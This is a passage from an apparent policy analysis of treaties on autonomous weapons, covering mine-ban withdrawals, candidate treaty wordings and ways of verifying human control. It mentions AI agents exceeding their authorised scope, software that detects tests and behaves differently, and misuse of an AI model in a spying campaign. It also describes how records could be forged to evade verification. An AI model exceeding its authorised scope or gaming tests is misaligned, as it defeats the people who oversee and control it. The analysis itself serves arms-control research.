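After the CCW produced only modest restrictions on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. They finished it the next year, under rules that allowed a vote. Norway similarly began the process that led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Parties to either treaty can adopt amendments by a two-thirds majority, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

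The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a closer precedent for governments that now have an agreed text but no mandate. Countries negotiated the treaty at the United Nations under a consensus rule, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block the final draft. A few days later, its supporters took the draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Russia and China abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it.

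A treaty on autonomous weapons made in this way could be stronger than any CCW protocol, because its supporters would not have to weaken it to satisfy Russia or the United States. It could ban targeting people and allow updates by vote. Critics are largely right that it would bind mainly the states that don't build these weapons, but they underestimate how such treaties affect states that don't join. Allies that join may refuse to host or transport the banned weapon, and banks may refuse to finance the companies that make it. The United States stayed out of the mine ban but for decades used almost no antipersonnel mines. The effect has limits, since the United States supplied such mines in 2024 to Ukraine, which was then a party to the ban.

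Negotiating in two forums also creates two sets of rules. Russia could comply with a weak CCW protocol and dismiss the stronger treaty as not binding on it. Working on the text in the CCW until 2028 and then moving it elsewhere would reduce this risk, because the military powers would have agreed to much of the wording before deciding not to join.

### The withdrawals from the mine ban

The Mine Ban Convention defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person and that will injure or kill. The definition doesn't specify a type of fuze or explosive, so it also covers a mine that detects people with a camera and a neural network. The ICRC borrowed the definition's wording for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

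In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention that bans anti-personnel mines, and Finland announced in April that it would do the same. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia never joined the ban and has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. The five governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that might slow an invasion. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

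The five countries left the mine ban because an invasion seemed more likely than when they had joined, not because anyone had invented a new mine. No definition could have prevented this, and an amendment procedure would not have helped, since they objected to the ban itself.

Drafters can make it slower to leave a treaty. The convention requires six months' notice, and a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not leave in the ordinary way. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention, although the text contains no procedure for this and several parties objected. Because of the clause, Ukraine formally remained a party when it considered the ban hardest to obey.

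### What the durable treaties had in common

The table compares the main treaties on three features that might explain how they fared.

| Treaty | Did the words cover later versions of the weapon? | Did important parties want the weapon? | Can parties update it without unanimity? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Yes | Increasingly | No | Lapsed |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Yes | Yes | No | Ignored in war |
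| ABM Treaty | Yes, on the better reading | Yes | No | Ended in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Yes, perhaps too broadly | Yes | No | Ended in 2019 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union, secretly | Partly | In force, with serious violations |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | In force, with some violations |
| Blinding lasers | Only if designed to blind | No | No | In force, apparently obeyed |
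| Cluster munitions | Mostly | Mostly no | Partly | In force, one withdrawal |
| Antipersonnel mines | Yes | Not until the war in Ukraine | Partly | In force, five withdrawals |

Good wording was almost as common among the treaties that collapsed as among those that lasted, so it cannot explain much of the difference. It did help in narrower ways. For example, the general-purpose criterion covered Novichok agents before the parties listed them, so nobody had to argue about whether they were legal. The treaties that lasted mostly dealt with weapons their members could do without. Several also had regular meetings where members could settle doubts about new technology, although the ABM Treaty, which collapsed, had those too.

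We cannot tell what caused any of this from about a dozen cases, counting the failed protocols and the Arms Trade Treaty. Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, which leaves about one treaty for each. The features also depend on each other. Governments readily accept voting and inspections for a weapon they don't want, so a strong institution may be a result of their willingness to give up the weapon and not the reason the ban lasts. We also know which armies wanted the weapon partly from the violations and withdrawals, so the middle column looks more predictive than it would have at the signing.

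The pattern still suggests that some parts of a treaty on autonomous weapons would last better than others. A ban on weapons whose targets users cannot predict may last, because commanders have little use for such weapons. A rule that someone must always be able to stop a drone may be less likely to last, because armies increasingly rely on drones that cannot always be stopped. The ban on targeting people falls between these two. Most armies now want autonomy mainly for attacking vehicles and radars, but an army short of infantry might come to want it for attacking soldiers as well.

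## Candidate wordings tested on future systems

On four mornings during the last Geneva session of 2026, UNIDIR ran workshops where delegates could apply IHL to realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, according to the meeting page of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The same method can test the wording of a treaty, provided some of the scenarios involve weapons that its drafters may not have had in mind. Four texts are worth testing:

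- **Approval.** A person must approve every target before a weapon attacks it.
- **Meaningful control.** Every individual attack must be under meaningful human control. Here this means that the user understands the weapon, knows enough about the circumstances and can fairly answer for the result.
- **The September formula.** The use of LAWS requires control and human judgement to comply with IHL. Among other measures, the weapon may not materially change its mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises the change.
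- **The fixed ban.** No autonomous weapon may target people. The others may attack only objects that are military by nature, away from civilians, and within limits on area, time and number of strikes. This is the ICRC's scheme without its separate ban on unpredictable weapons.

A text fails if an army can follow its wording and still defeat the drafters' purpose. Forbidding a weapon does not by itself count as failure. In the table, "Missing word" means better drafting could solve the problem, and "Premise gone" means the text relies on something about people or weapons that is no longer true.

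| Case | Approval | Meaningful control | September formula | Fixed ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon that goes on learning | Holds | Holds | Missing word | Missing word |
| Drone made autonomous by an update | Holds | Holds | Missing word | Holds |
| Swarm that divides up its targets | Holds | Missing word | Holds | Missing word |
| Cyber operation with physical effects | Missing word | Holds | Missing word | Premise gone |
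| Decision-support system | Missing word | Missing word | Missing word | Missing word |
| AI agent that plans the attack | Premise gone | Holds | Premise gone | Missing word |
| Machine more accurate than soldiers | Premise gone if accuracy is the only reason | Holds | Holds | Premise gone if accuracy is the only reason |

Meaningful control does well partly because it is a broad standard that can apply to almost any invention. But each army would decide for itself whether the people using its weapons understand them well enough.

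### Learning weapons and software updates

Suppose an army's lawyers review a drone that recognises tanks. After each flight, its software adjusts itself using the video the drone recorded. A year later the drone looks the same, but nobody has reviewed the current version of the software that picks its targets.

No public evidence shows that an army has fielded a weapon that changes its own target profile during an attack. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that AI-enhanced drones can already adapt to their environment without human intervention, according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* But a drone can adapt its route without changing what it treats as a target. A slower kind of learning is routine, with developers retraining the software on video from the front and loading the new version onto the drones.

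Small updates can together change many of the software's answers. Suppose each of twelve monthly updates changes the answer for 2 per cent of vehicles, and that the changes are independent and never cancel out. After the twelfth update, the software's answer differs from the one the lawyers reviewed for about 22 per cent of vehicles (1 − 0.98^12).

The approval rule still works here because the officer looks at each vehicle herself, no matter how the software found it. She needs a picture of the vehicle, because a label from the software would reflect only what the software has learned. The meaningful control requirement is also clear in this case. The officer trained on the drone that the lawyers reviewed, so she must not launch the current one until someone has tested it and told her how it differs.

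The September formula restricts changes to mission parameters such as the type of target and the area. But if the drone learns to classify certain tractors as tanks, the target type in its orders is still "tanks", so no parameter has changed. Drafters could fix this by adding the target profile to the things that only a human may change.

Repeated legal reviews would also help. Peru told the September meeting that it was particularly important to review substantive modifications of existing systems, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the word "significant" from the draft's provisions on reviews to avoid "unnecessarily permissive interpretations", such as judging each monthly update on its own.

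The fixed ban has a similar gap. The ICRC's proposed wording covers weapons "designed or used" so that people trigger them. A drone designed to attack military lorries might learn that armed men often stand next to them, and start reacting to the men, although nobody designed or used it for that purpose. The wording also covers a target profile that otherwise represents people, so the ban would apply once the profile had changed, but by then the drone might already have killed someone. The ICRC's separate ban on unpredictable weapons would close the gap, and so would a rule that the profile must not change after legal review.

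Some writers think that a weapon's ability to learn makes no difference to who is responsible for what it does. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (2020) holds that even self-learning systems can only follow their programming, and that humans remain responsible for unintended effects that were foreseeable. This does not resolve Sparrow's problem of who is responsible when a learning weapon behaves in a way nobody could have foreseen.

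A software update can also make a piloted drone autonomous, and this is largely possible already. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 small computers that let hand-flown drones follow and hit a target by themselves. Once a drone has such a computer and a good camera, it may need only new software to search for its own targets.

The approval rule, meaningful control and the fixed ban all apply to the updated drone because they govern how an army uses it, whatever it could do when the army bought it. The September formula also applies once the army installs the new software. The drafters would have to add a sentence about software that an army holds but has not installed to make sure that the army reviews the drone and trains its crews before installation.

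### Swarms

A swarm can divide targets among its members without any drone choosing its own. Suppose two drones must attack two tanks, with these flight times:

| | To tank 1 | To tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 30 s | 40 s |
| Drone B | 35 s | 90 s |

If drone A takes tank 1, the nearer one, drone B must fly for 90 seconds, for a total of 120 seconds. If they swap targets, the total is 75 seconds. Software that minimises total flight time therefore sends drone A to tank 2. It does so because of drone B's position, so it makes little sense to say that drone A selected its target. Larger swarms can reach this kind of result without a central computer by exchanging bids over the radio.

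Small drone swarms already exist. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred missions, typically with three drones. People set the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. This is still far from a swarm that finds dozens of targets and assigns them to its drones by itself.

The September formula handles swarms well because of the phrase "one or more weapons". The June 2026 draft, which Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes, used this phrase to describe a combination of weapons with integrated components. The whole swarm can therefore count as one system, and nobody has to work out which drone selected the target. If the officer has picked out a particular formation of tanks herself, the swarm falls outside the characterisation, even though software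 decides which drone hits which tank. That seems right, because she has decided what to attack.

The approval rule also holds, since it applies to the tanks, not the drones. But it would slow a large swarm. If forty drones find forty vehicles in two minutes, the officer has three seconds for each vehicle, so most of the drones would have to wait while she checks the targets.

The wording that requires meaningful control over "individual attacks" still doesn't define an attack, so an army could count the release of the whole swarm as one. The fixed ban has a similar problem, because forty drones could each stay within its limits of one strike and one square kilometre. To prevent this, the drafters would have to apply the limits to the whole swarm.

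### Cyber operations with physical effects

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010 and usually attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It spread from computer to computer but sabotaged only industrial controllers connected to motors in a particular arrangement. That arrangement worked much like a target profile.

Stuxnet followed a fixed program, whereas newer AI systems can choose many of their own steps. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. People intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. The campaign stole information but did no physical damage. There is no public evidence that an AI system has selected its own targets in an operation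 that caused physical damage.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, tried to measure human control over such operations. They score five things from 0 to 1 and weight them: how well the state understands the system (0.25), how well it can predict its actions (0.25), whether it can override them (0.30), how much time it has to intervene (0.10), and whether it can audit them afterwards (0.10). For Stuxnet, the result is

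0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.44.

If the most civilian-looking target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, they would require 0.875. None of the eleven documented operations they studied reaches that figure.

Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and the threshold as illustrative. Their example shows why a total score would make a poor treaty rule. A system with full marks on everything else and 0.60 for override scores 0.88 and passes, although 0.5 on their scale describes an off switch that depends on a link that may be unavailable. They therefore also check each score separately, which is the more useful part of the test. If a target is certainly civilian, the score hardly matters, because the law forbids attacking it however good the control is.

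The meaningful control wording covers cyber operations because it applies to attacks and does not mention any type of weapon. It would usually rule out malware that spreads by itself, since the user cannot know which machines it will reach. The approval rule would need to define "target", which for Stuxnet could mean only the centrifuges or every computer the worm infected on the way to them.

The September formula belongs to a convention on conventional weapons, and it is uncertain whether malware counts as a conventional weapon. Governments could settle the question by agreeing to add a few words about cyber means.

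The fixed ban relies on limits that don't work well on a network. A limit on area works only if the harm stays close to the weapon, but malware that shuts down a power station can cut off a hospital 50 kilometres away. Replacing the area with a list of permitted networks would limit where the software runs but not who loses electricity. A time limit would work better, and Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

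### Decision-support systems and AI agents

In the AFP report, Rickli called the scope of the Geneva talks "very narrow" because it leaves out much of the AI that armies use, particularly for generating targets. He said American forces had attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Decision-support systems are therefore the only case here that armies already use on a large scale, yet most definitions exclude them.

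Systems that leave the formal decision to a person are outside the definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the Pentagon's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. They cover a radar-homing munition with simple electronics but not software that sorts through millions of intercepted messages. SIPRI likewise distinguishes autonomous weapons from "broader applications of military AI" in its account of governance in 2025.

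A bill in the U.S. Congress defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The "or" seems to cover a system that only identifies targets, but the bill follows the Pentagon in treating a weapon that only points out targets to an operator as semi-autonomous.

The September formula also excludes these systems, because it requires that the weapon be able to engage a target by itself. One fix would be to restore a provision from the July 2024 draft, which still counted a weapon as autonomous if the later human input was only nominal. Having an officer who approves everything on her screen would then no longer exclude the system from the treaty, at least if the list feeds directly into a weapon. The treaty would need a separate clause for lists that staff pass on to pilots or gunners.

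The approval rule covers every target, so in principle it applies to target lists, but it would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs. A rule requiring meaningful control would need the same details, although critics could at least cite the word "meaningful" to object when the officer approves hundreds of targets a day.

Drafters could not simply extend the fixed ban on target profiles that represent people to systems that generate target lists. The ban would then cover any software-generated list of enemy commanders, even if staff had spent weeks checking every name. Drafters would instead need to impose duties about checking and evidence.

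An AI agent, software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, is a harder case. Suppose a headquarters instructs a general-purpose agent to keep enemy supplies from reaching a town before Friday. The agent reads the intelligence, picks a bridge and eleven lorries as targets, assigns a missile to the bridge and drones to the lorries, and sets the search area and time limit for each drone. An officer approves the plan.

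Parts of such a system already exist. Military Times reported that software ranked targets and drafted legal justifications in the war against Iran. In September 2025, an American general described an Air Force experiment in which software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. No public evidence shows that a general-purpose agent has planned an attack and assigned the weapons without people doing much of the work in between.

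The approval rule assumes that choosing the target is the decision that matters, and that the officer knows something about the target independently of the machine. Here the agent also chose the weapons and the timing, rejected the alternatives and wrote the summary she reads. The drafters could require her to approve the weapons and timing as well, but that would add little human control if all her information comes from the agent.

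The September formula is written for a machine that works within mission parameters set by people. In this case the agent writes the parameters and the officer authorises them. If she authorises a broad plan, the agent may not need to change any drone's parameters in flight, because it can launch another drone with different ones. The clause would forbid an unauthorised change, but an army could not assume that an agent would obey it, because AI developers reported in 2026 that some agents had exceeded their authorised scope. Engineers could give the drones built-in limits that the agent cannot edit, but those limits would not govern the choice of the bridge.

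A requirement of meaningful control would forbid the operation unless somebody understood the agent well enough to foresee what kind of plan it might produce. This would be hard to satisfy because tests cover only a small part of what a general-purpose agent can do. Under pressure, an army might well claim that ordinary testing was enough.

The limits in the fixed ban would still apply to each drone, whoever or whatever had planned its mission. But the agent could use phone records to locate a particular man and send a drone to his coordinates. The drone reacts to a position, so it has no target profile that represents a person. The drafters could close this gap by applying the ban to the agent and the drone together, borrowing the idea of a combination from the September text.

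### A machine that makes fewer mistakes

The last case is a machine that has proved better than soldiers at distinguishing civilians from combatants. Nobody has published evidence of such a machine from combat, though Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to a United Nations transcript. If one did exist, it would defeat any requirement of human control whose only justification is accuracy. The argument is roughly this:

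1. The law requires human control only because people protect civilians from a machine's mistakes.
2. This machine makes fewer mistakes than people do.
3. Replacing its choices with human ones would therefore kill more civilians.
4. The duty to choose means of attack that spare civilians may then require an army to use the machine where feasible.

The argument is stronger against some kinds of control than others. Suppose soldiers in a valley would destroy 100 tanks and nine civilian vehicles, while the machine would destroy 100 tanks and two civilian vehicles. If soldiers have to choose every target, seven more civilian vehicles are destroyed. But if the machine proposes targets and an officer can only refuse them, she cannot add a wrongful strike. If she caught one of the machine's two mistakes but wrongly refused ten tanks, civilians would be slightly safer and the army would destroy ten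 fewer tanks.

The approval rule endangers civilians mainly when approval is impossible. If the enemy jams the communications link, the army may use artillery or infantry instead of the machine, and more civilians may die. Someone who supports the rule only for the sake of accuracy should want an exception when communications are jammed, and that exception would cover many of the attacks for which armies want autonomy.

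Those who base control on responsibility can reply that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control, as Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintains. The machine in the valley still destroys two civilian vehicles, and the occupants' families can reasonably ask who is responsible. However, an officer who knows the machine's error rate and chooses where to release it can answer for her decision without having approved each target. The reply therefore supports meaningful control, and probably the September formula, better than it supports the approval rule.

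The reply based on dignity does not depend on error rates. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, objected in an AFP interview that weapons that target people reduce them to data, so a machine process decides who lives and who dies (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). His objection is a reason to keep the fixed ban on targeting people, but it does not explain why a person should approve an attack on an unmanned radar.

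If a machine could reliably recognise surrender and injury, the ICRC's legal case for the fixed ban would weaken but not disappear, because the ICRC also worries about who will acquire these weapons. Police may use force only as a last resort, and correctly identifying a suspect does not show that force is necessary. Armed groups and governments that attack civilians could also use the machine, and the better it distinguished civilians from soldiers, the more useful it would be to them.

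## Whether compliance could be checked

An army that has promised to keep people in control of its weapons may break the promise if it expects not to be caught. Verification mechanisms give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Much of the recent work on verification, such as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), concerns large-scale AI, which runs in data centres that inspectors could visit, whereas the computer in a drone is small enough to fit in a hand.

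JAPCC's *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* explains that during the Cold War, governments mostly verified arms control by detecting and counting easily recognised weapons. Slides by the German physicist Jürgen Altmann for ISODARCO, a school on disarmament, include two American satellite pictures from 1961 and 1962 that reveal a new Soviet missile base. Smaller differences required inspectors on the ground. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent of this measurement. Researchers cannot yet explain how a neural network works inside well enough to convince one another of what it will do.

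Counting drones reveals nothing about human control either, because a drone's autonomy can change from one attack to the next.

### What an inspector could see

Inspectors who visit the officer's base before she launches her aircraft could photograph it, count its warheads and check whether it has a radio receiver. If it has none, it probably flies without human control after launch, but a receiver doesn't show that anyone uses it. The army is unlikely to let foreigners read the software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that even if inspectors read it and found nothing, the army could quickly load a different version after they left. A demonstration flight would not be conclusive either, because software can recognise a test and behave differently. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

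Armies also have to develop and test autonomous weapons, and *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that they could hardly hide this work on a large scale. That argument is less convincing now that developers retrain drone software on video from the front and test the new version in combat.

During an attack, observers can look for behaviour that human operators could not produce. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests measuring how fast drones react and whether hundreds of them adapt together to unexpected events. Altmann adds that a swarm may split into more independent groups than an army has operators to control. But forty drones that hit forty vehicles within two minutes may only have flown to coordinates that staff entered beforehand.

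An attack may leave wreckage with flight logs and images in its memory. Kallenborn considers a missing receiver strong evidence that a drone acted autonomously, and a missing AI chip strong evidence that it did not. But the Molniya drone without a control antenna may have been flying to a building that a person had picked, and a radar-homing munition chooses its target without an AI chip. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. In the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone as the UN panel alleged, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have such technology.

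### Sealed records of each attack

Since inspectors can't establish beforehand that a drone will never attack on its own, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards that a person controlled each attack. It would work as follows:

1. The control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, a camera view of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and the responsible commander.
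2. When she orders the attack, a tamper-proof device computes a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of the record up to and including her order. It stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because anyone may know how its hardware and software work.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the drone. That box also stores the time at which the weapon fired and a hash of the drone's own data.
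4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes and check the boxes. The army keeps the records.
5. If somebody questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

A hash is a short code computed from a file of any size, such as a video. Changing a single bit of the video changes the hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly recover the video from its hash or make another video with the same hash.

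Suppose survivors claim that a drone attacked their minibus on its own. The army hands over a video in which an operator marks the minibus and orders the attack at 14:07:20. If the video's hash matches the one inspectors collected earlier, the army has not altered the video since sealing it. If the drone's box contains the same hash and shows that the weapon fired at 14:07:24, the order came before the shot, and the drone was in contact with the operator's station around the time of the attack. Altmann would let the organisation choose attacks at random as well as follow up suspicions. It would wait some months, until the records would no longer help the enemy.

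But a matching hash doesn't prove that the record was genuine when the army sealed it. Software could choose the minibus, issue the operator's command electronically and add old footage of her hands before the box computes the hash. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a command came from a particular person. They would make forgery harder by requiring physical keys that the operator and commander must keep with them. An army could also set the station's clock a few seconds slow, so that an order sent after the shot would appear to come before it.

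Withholding a record is easier than forging one. An army could leave some drones off the register, report that a control station had burned down, or refuse to reveal a secret sensor. The treaty would have to specify what happens when a record is missing. For example, it could require the army to show by other means who ordered the attack. An honest army's records would also reveal some information if stolen. Gubrud and Altmann write that the hashes would be gibberish to a thief, but the times stored with them would show when and how often the army attacks.

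A drone that destroys itself in the attack also destroys its glass box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the station just before it is destroyed, and that the station then compute both hashes. This suits a lock-on drone if the pilot marks the vehicle before she loses the link, but a cheat would then have to tamper with only one device. Altmann acknowledges that cheating still needs systematic study. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, was therefore too confident in claiming that the scheme should be a sufficient deterrent.

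### Records for weapons that choose their own targets

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for a treaty that bans most autonomous weapons and allows remotely controlled ones. In 2024 Altmann still thought that weapons which search a region for targets did not exist, although the Harpy had arguably done so for decades. By August 2026 the ICRC was describing autonomous weapons as real and spreading fast. The September set of elements allows such weapons, so a video of a hand on a button would not show whether the officer's aircraft complied.

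The same method could seal a record of her decisions before launch. The army would deposit hashes of her orders, the pictures and estimates she relied on, and the aircraft's software. After a disputed strike, investigators could compare her orders with the time and place of the impact, and see whether she had known about the clinic. They could also use the software's hash to detect any change since the legal review, provided the aircraft ran the version on file.

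*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a related system for military autonomy in general. The army would register the state of each system's AI model and tie the weapons review to that state. The device would not carry out any manoeuvre outside its mission plan, even without a radio link, and would return its records when it reconnects. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, which will have to deal with aircraft that cannot return their records because they are destroyed in the attack, such as those that dive into a tank.

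### Reports, reviews and contracts

Governments could begin with measures that reveal less. Altmann suggests that they exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely controlled weapons, as European states did for tanks, and let others observe manoeuvres. Each government could also report yearly on its types of autonomous weapon, what each type's target profile describes, and whether it has passed a legal review. Outsiders can compare such reports with what they find on battlefields. Gubrud and Altmann note that a non-governmental monitor already does this for the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, and in practice serves as their independent verification.

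States could also share how they review weapons. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS encouraged them to do so voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* supports sharing because testing is expensive and states could learn cheaper methods from each other. However, a government can publish a very good review procedure and still not follow it, for example when it wants a drone quickly.

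Procurement contracts create evidence that is harder to ignore, because a supplier has to deliver what they specify. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), recommends that armies write explicit, testable requirements before they invite bids. It also recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and have suppliers' claims tested independently. A contract for the officer's aircraft could require that it stay inside its search area, seal its logs, and mistake no more than a stated share of tractors for tanks in fog. If it later destroyed a tractor, a court or parliament could ask for the test results.

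Goussac and Boulanin show how the rush to field weapons threatens thorough legal review. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and it is unclear from public documents how they could be reviewed thoroughly in that time. Ukraine reportedly puts products from its defence technology platform through a legal and ethical review but has released few details. Britain began testing AI models against its defence ministry's benchmarks in November 2025. These checks may improve a country's own conduct, but a rival government has little reason to trust results it can't see.

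Independent investigators could examine a particular strike if the parties let them in. The First Additional Protocol provides for a fact-finding commission, which was established in 1991 but did not carry out its first investigation until 2017. The attacked side often has the wreckage and the attacker has the logs, and either may have a reason to tamper with the evidence it holds.

### Obligations that leave evidence

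| Obligation | Possible evidence | How an army could explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | A target profile for people in a captured drone, test videos, sales brochures | It claims that someone picked each victim |
| Cap on strikes | Number of warheads, impact points, flight logs | It counts each drone in a swarm as a separate attack |
| Limits on area and time | Launch time, impact points, sealed orders | It sets very wide limits |
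| Ability to stop the weapon | A working receiver, a demonstration | It blames jamming |
| Approval of every target | A sealed record of each order | It has an officer approve everything |
| Careful judgement of civilian harm | Notes and pictures from before the launch | It writes the same reasons for every attack |

An enemy or a journalist can find some evidence of a banned weapon or an excessive number of strikes without the army's help. Evidence that officers used their judgement is mostly in the army's own files, and is ambiguous even there. If an officer approves 240 targets in a shift, the sealed records will show that the approvals came two minutes apart. That is good reason for suspicion, but slower approvals would not prove that she had thought about each target. Drafters who care about judgement could therefore also limit the rate of approvals, which investigators can measure.

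### Treaties without inspectors

Critics object that a treaty nobody can verify restrains only honest governments and gives the others an advantage. An American commission on AI and national security, which Altmann quotes, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but also recommended looking for technical solutions.

Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although these bans have no compliance measures. Armies leave such weapons out of their doctrine and training, companies lose the market for them, and governments can refuse export licences. Prosecution is also possible, since in 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court added the use of blinding lasers to its list of war crimes, for states that accept the amendment.

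Many arms control treaties have no inspectors. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 during a two-day research event and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues consider agreements without oversight fragile, but their count doesn't show that states break them more often. States did violate the biological weapons ban, which has no formal verification, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But states don't always make full use of inspectors when a treaty provides them. The same paper notes that no party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever triggered a challenge inspection.

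The reply works best for weapons that armies hardly want, such as blinding lasers. It is weaker for a rule that makes drones slower or useless under jamming, because an army may win battles by secretly breaking it. But the objection doesn't apply to every duty. An army must spare civilians even if its enemy does not, so a treaty that only spells out this duty takes away no lawful advantage.

### How much detection would make restraint stable

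A small example shows how the gain from cheating affects how much detection a treaty needs. Two rival states, A and B, have agreed that people will supervise their weapons. Each can comply or secretly field faster, unsupervised weapons. The numbers are invented and show the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

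If cheating can't be detected, states A and B each gain by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with a payoff of 1, although they could each have had 3 if both had complied.

Assume that B complies and detects cheating by A with probability *p*. If B detects cheating, it immediately fields the same weapons, and both states get 1. Assume also that each state knows the numbers, chooses once, cares only about its average result, and never accuses an honest rival. Cheating then gives A an average of 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 5 − 4*p*. If B would detect more than half of all attempts to cheat (*p* > 0.5), this is less than the 3 A gets from complying, so restraint is stable.

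Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Assumption | Value of cheating undetected | Value if detected | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B responds at once | 5 | 1 | Above 50% |
| Sanctions also cost A 1 | 5 | 0 | Above 40% |
| Unsupervised weapons bring a larger advantage | 9 | 1 | Above 75% |
| A keeps its advantage for half the war before B finds out | 5 | 3 | No level is enough |
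| The same delay, but sanctions cost A 2 | 5 | 1 | Above 50% |
| Cheating brings little | 2 | 1 | None |

Delay is a problem for sealed records because the organisation would open them only months after an attack. By then A may have won the war, so late discovery deters A only if a penalty follows. Mistaken accusations also raise the share of cheating that B must detect. If they destroy the agreement in 10 per cent of cases even when both states comply, complying is worth only 2.8, and B must detect more than 55 per cent of cheating.

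Imperfect detection also doesn't help states that already distrust each other. If A expects B to cheat and complies anyway, A gets 1 if it detects the cheating and 0 if it misses it, so its average payoff is *p*, the probability of detection. Cheating gives A 1 for certain, so A will cheat too unless detection is perfect.

The organisation could in principle reach the 50 per cent threshold by opening fairly few records. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks in a year, 20 of them without human control. If the organisation opens 34 records at random, it has just over a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the army forged the records of those 20 attacks and investigators recognise only half of the forgeries they open, they need to open about 68 records. But if the army used unregistered drones for those attacks, there are no records of them to open.
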